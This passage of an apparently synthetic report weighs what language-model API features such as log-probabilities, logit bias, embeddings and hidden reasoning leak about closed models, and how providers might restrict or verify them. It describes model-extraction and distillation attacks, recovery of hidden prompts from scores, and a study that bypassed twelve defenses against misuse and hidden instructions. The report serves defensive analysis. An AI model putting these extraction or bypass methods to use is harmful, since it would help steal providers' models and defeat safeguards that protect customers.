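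| Embeddings | Companies that search or sort documents | Sometimes the model's width; enough to train a working copy; the text behind stored vectors | None for copying; for stored text, strict control of the database | Little for access control; worse search if the provider degrades the vectors |
| Streaming | People reading long answers as they arrive | The topic, and sometimes the wording, of other people's chats | Equal packets at fixed intervals | Slower delivery and more data |
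| Shared prompt caches | Customers who repeat long instructions | Whether someone else sent the same opening; one embedding model's general design | A separate cache for each organization | Slightly fewer cache hits |
| Encrypted reasoning blocks | Agents working on long tasks | Readable reasoning, including customers' passwords | Tying each block to its organization and conversation, which left a small success rate | Programs that edit earlier messages lose reasoning |

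In three rows (log-probabilities that reflect logit bias, shared caches and reasoning blocks), the restriction takes little away from most customers. Streaming and embeddings are harder to restrict because the leak comes from the same property that customers pay for, and providers have settled for partial protection.

### Protecting the model first

In a 2024 report on securing model weights, the US research institute RAND advises developers to keep copies of the weights on few systems, give few people access to them, and harden the interfaces to the model against theft. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security checklists, applies the same thinking to API features. As Zhou and colleagues note, its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models includes copying a model through its API under "Unbounded Consumption". OWASP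 advises providers to restrict or obscure logit bias and log-probabilities.

This advice is cautious but blunt. The 2024 extractions relied on using the two features together, and OpenAI made such extractions much more expensive by separating the features. Obscuring the numbers can also give false confidence, because an outsider can average away noise that the provider draws afresh for every request.

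Distillation is a better argument for withholding scores. Suppose the toy model from the beginning of the report answers "tea" to two prompts. The first prompt produces an internal value of 0.5 and probabilities of 55% for tea, 33% for coffee and 12% for soup. The second produces an internal value of 2 and probabilities of 88%, 12% and 0.2%. A student model trained on the text gets "tea" both times, but one trained on the probabilities also learns that coffee was a serious alternative for the first prompt.

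Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, measure this extra information as

*I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*),

which is how much the scores *Z* reveal about the input *X* once the correct next token *Y* is known. Their defense multiplies the model's logits by an extra matrix before anyone sees them. They train the matrix to keep the correct token likely while changing what a student would learn. To do this they run a stand-in student, and push the direction in which the altered scores would adjust its weights away from the direction the original scores would have given. In tests on several models, including the Llama 3 family, the defense made four distillation methods much less effective while preserving the models' accuracy.

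The paper proves that multiplying by a matrix can't increase the measure, but that alone doesn't guarantee a decrease, so the protection depends on the training and on how well the stand-in resembles a real distiller's student. The defense also does nothing about the leak of 2024. If **M** is the added matrix, the logits become

**M** · **W** · *g(p)*,

and **M** · **W** has as many columns as **W** had. The scores still fill a space no larger than the hidden dimension, so an outsider with complete scores could find the width as before. A provider would need separate defenses for its architecture and for its model's abilities.

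### Letting customers check what they are served

Finlayson and colleagues defended log-probabilities in 2024 as a way for customers to notice when a model changes. Chauvin and colleagues describe people who depend on a model staying the same, such as developers whose software might break, researchers who need to reproduce results, and regulators who assess a model once and assume the provider keeps serving it.

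A provider may change a model to save money, speed it up or block a newly discovered way of misusing it. Some changes are unintentional. In 2025, xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times, and the company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other. Chauvin and colleagues hope their results will lead customers to demand log-probabilities, especially for open models.

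The case for offering log-probabilities is strongest for open models because the host has no secret weights to protect. Anyone can download Llama's last layer. Log-probabilities could still expose a hidden prompt or a customer's privately trained version, but for an unmodified model, following OWASP's advice would take a useful check away from customers and protect almost nothing. Nearly all of the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found were in open models.

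Customers of closed models can already watch for changes using text alone, for a few dollars a year. But providers of reasoning models also charge for hidden tokens, which often outnumber the answer tokens by more than ten to one, and Zhou and colleagues point out that customers can't check the count. Log-probabilities wouldn't help them do so. Zhou and colleagues also compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including OWASP's list, the EU AI Act and Chinese rules on generative AI. None requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens they were billed for.

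Anyone can check the digital signature that proves a website's identity without learning anything useful about the private key. A customer who checks a model through its scores, however, learns something about the weights. Researchers have started to develop checks that avoid this leak. According to Zhou and colleagues, zkLLM can prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights. It works for models with up to 13 billion weights, but each proof takes up to 15 minutes. With TOPLOC, the provider publishes short fingerprints of the model's internal values for an auditor to check. CoIn does something similar for hidden reasoning tokens and caught up to 94.7% of attempts to inflate the count.

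All three need the provider's cooperation. Of the 20 defenses against a dishonest or prying provider in Zhou and colleagues' survey, customers can use only six by themselves. Five of those disguise the customer's own text, and the sixth compares samples of the model's answers with samples from a reference copy. Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, so customers can compare the service only with its own earlier answers.

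### Access for vetted users

A provider could give ordinary customers less access and approved auditors more. OpenAI already sorts customers this way for dangerous capabilities. Its changelog describes Daybreak, a program for people who defend computer systems. One tier provides general models for defensive work, and another requires separate approval for models trained to reproduce attacks. Approved organizations can also use GPT-6 Rosalind for biological research.

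These programs control what a model will do for someone, but the changelog describes no similar tier for seeing more of a model's scores. OpenAI may already be able to create one. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "You are not allowed to request logprobs from this model", which suggests that permission can depend on the account. The best precedent is OpenAI's arrangement with Carlini's team, which tested live models with permission and kept the sensitive results secret.

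Vetting is a weaker control for scores than for capabilities. A provider that catches someone misusing a hacking model can end their access, which removes most of the help the model gave them. But if one approved user publishes a map of a model's output space, everyone can use it until the provider changes the last layer. Vetting also has to catch impostors, like those behind the fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns. Auditors may hesitate to report bad news if the provider selects them and can dismiss them.

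Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a trusted third party check disputed answers against the model's ellipse. The ellipse works like a shared secret key, which can be used to create valid messages as well as check them, so a dishonest auditor could invent scores that pass the test. Courts or regulators relying on this check would have to trust the auditor as well as the provider, which is a reason to prefer proofs that anyone can verify.

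### Where the comparison with cryptography fails

A model's output, unlike a cipher's, has to reveal something about the secret behind it, because that is what customers pay for. Even when Fang and colleagues' measure is zero because the scores contain nothing beyond the correct token, a student model can still train on the tokens. A provider can decide how much to reveal for a given price and test whether a feature reveals more than it intended.

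A partial leak also has different consequences for a cryptographic key and a language model. An attacker who learns part of a key can often find the rest, as in Brumley and Boneh's attack on OpenSSL. There is no known way to calculate a language model's earlier layers from its last one, so leaking the last layer was less serious than the comparison with keys suggests. But an imperfect copy of a model is still a usable product, unlike an imperfect copy of a key. The student models that Anthropic trained on Claude's reasoning solved most of a set of software problems without containing any of Claude's weights, so counting stolen weights underestimates what a provider can lose.

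The third difference is that a model is harder to replace than a key. TLS could destroy its keys after one wrong guess because every session creates new ones, but training a new model takes months and a great deal of money. Even when a provider replaces its weights, a stolen copy of the old ones works as well as before, while a stolen key is useless for messages encrypted under a new one.

Model secrets do lose value quickly, though. According to OpenAI's changelog, the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so the first two were each its top general model for only eight to eleven weeks. A provider may gain enough from a restriction that delays a competitor by a few months, even though a cryptographer would consider it a failure because an encrypted message may need to stay secret for decades. The roughly 12-fold rise in the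 cost of extraction after March 2024 therefore seems more worthwhile, although it would still not stop a rich competitor.

These differences change what counts as success more than they change the defenses, because fresh noise and partial patches have the same weaknesses in both fields.

### Log-probabilities without logit bias, worked through

A hypothetical provider has a closed model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The provider is deciding whether to return the 20 most likely tokens at each position with their log-probabilities. Customers can't use logit bias to change the log-probabilities.

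The provider should first check whether the numbers it returns are enough to recover the secret it cares about most. For the last layer, it can do this by comparing the number of known values with the number of unknowns. Twenty log-probabilities give 19 gaps between logits, but each new prompt has its own internal vector, which adds 4,096 unknowns. After 1,000 prompts an outsider has 19,000 gaps and about 4.1 million unknowns, plus the weights themselves, and more prompts only widen the shortfall. In 2024 logit bias removed this protection by letting customers collect thousands of scores for the same prompt. The provider is safe from that method as long as the list stays far shorter than the hidden dimension and no other setting lets customers choose which tokens appear in it. It has to recheck this whenever it adds a feature.

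The counting argument rules out only one method of finding a model's width. Ellis and colleagues showed in 2026 that an outsider can roughly estimate it by other means, so the provider shouldn't build a defense that depends on keeping the width secret.

It should then find out what customers would do without the numbers. In OpenAI's headline example, the model gave "Art" a probability of 97%. A customer without log-probabilities could ask the same question many times and count the answers. If *p* is the true probability and *s* the acceptable error, this takes about

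*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) / *s*² = (0.97 × 0.03) / 0.01² ≈ 291 answers

for an error of one percentage point. OpenAI's API reference allows up to 128 answers per request and charges for the tokens in all of them. That is affordable when each answer is a single word, but a reasoning model may charge for 291 rounds of reasoning. Someone who only needs the label has a better alternative. OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since October 22, returns answers in a fixed form to as many as 400 questions per request, though the changelog doesn't mention a confidence score.

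The customers who would lose most are therefore those who need to know how sure the model is, or who need the scores of particular labels, like the one who started *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*. A list of the top 20 tokens serves the first group well and the second only partly. Google tried a daily quota, which served neither group. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a customer who reached it after three requests called the feature "unusable". A quota can slow down extraction, but a program that checks every answer needs log-probabilities for every answer.

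The remaining leaks from a short list are modest. The list can reveal the number format, which is of little use to a competitor. It can reveal details of a picture, but only to someone who sees the scores without the picture, and the provider can warn developers about that. It probably helps distillers somewhat. Fang and colleagues' results don't show how much, because they concern distillers who see every score instead of 20. The campaigns Anthropic described targeted reasoning, code and tool use, which are available as text.

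If the model does hidden reasoning before it answers, the provider should be more cautious. The scores for the answer depend on that reasoning as well as on the prompt, and Nazir and colleagues recovered many hidden prompts from the scores of the text that followed them. Their method needed thousands of scores per token, so 20 per token may be far too few, but the provider would have to test that. The scores may also be less useful to customers, because a model that has already reasoned to a conclusion is likely to give it a probability close to 100% even when it is wrong. Either consideration could explain OpenAI's rule, as could a wish for simpler settings, since the rule also removes temperature, which returns no numbers.

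The provider needs to measure the leak before release instead of relying on published defenses. Zhou and colleagues found that 45 of 70 studies of attacks or measurements (64%) included a live commercial service, compared with 15 of 50 defenses (30%). None of the 50 defenses works by limiting the log-probabilities, logit bias or embeddings that customers receive. The survey's searches ended in June 2026, before Boyle and colleagues published their keyed noise, and Zhou and colleagues caution that it undercounts recent work, so the gap may be slightly smaller than it looks.

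Tests by a defense's own designers are also unreliable. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which Nasr and others tested twelve defenses against misuse and hidden instructions and bypassed all of them, most more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

Unlike outside researchers, the provider knows the right answer. It can collect everything a customer could obtain within the spending limits, apply the published methods, and compare the result with its real weights and hidden prompts. It should then record how many requests it tried and the smallest leak they could have detected. After that, it can invite outsiders to look for leaks under an agreement like the one OpenAI made with Carlini's team.

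A provider should also plan how it would withdraw the feature. Removing a field is quick, but it can break software that customers have built around it, as it did when Gemini customers' requests suddenly failed. A provider could offer log-probabilities with a published promise to give notice before removing them, but reserve the right to act at once if somebody demonstrates a serious leak.

On the present evidence, returning 20 unbiased log-probabilities from a model that isn't reasoning is a reasonable choice, because customers clearly benefit and the leaks researchers have demonstrated are small. For a reasoning model, the provider should withhold log-probabilities until it has tested what they reveal about the hidden text. Complete lists should go only to vetted auditors, if anyone, because the counting argument for the last layer's safety no longer holds at that length.
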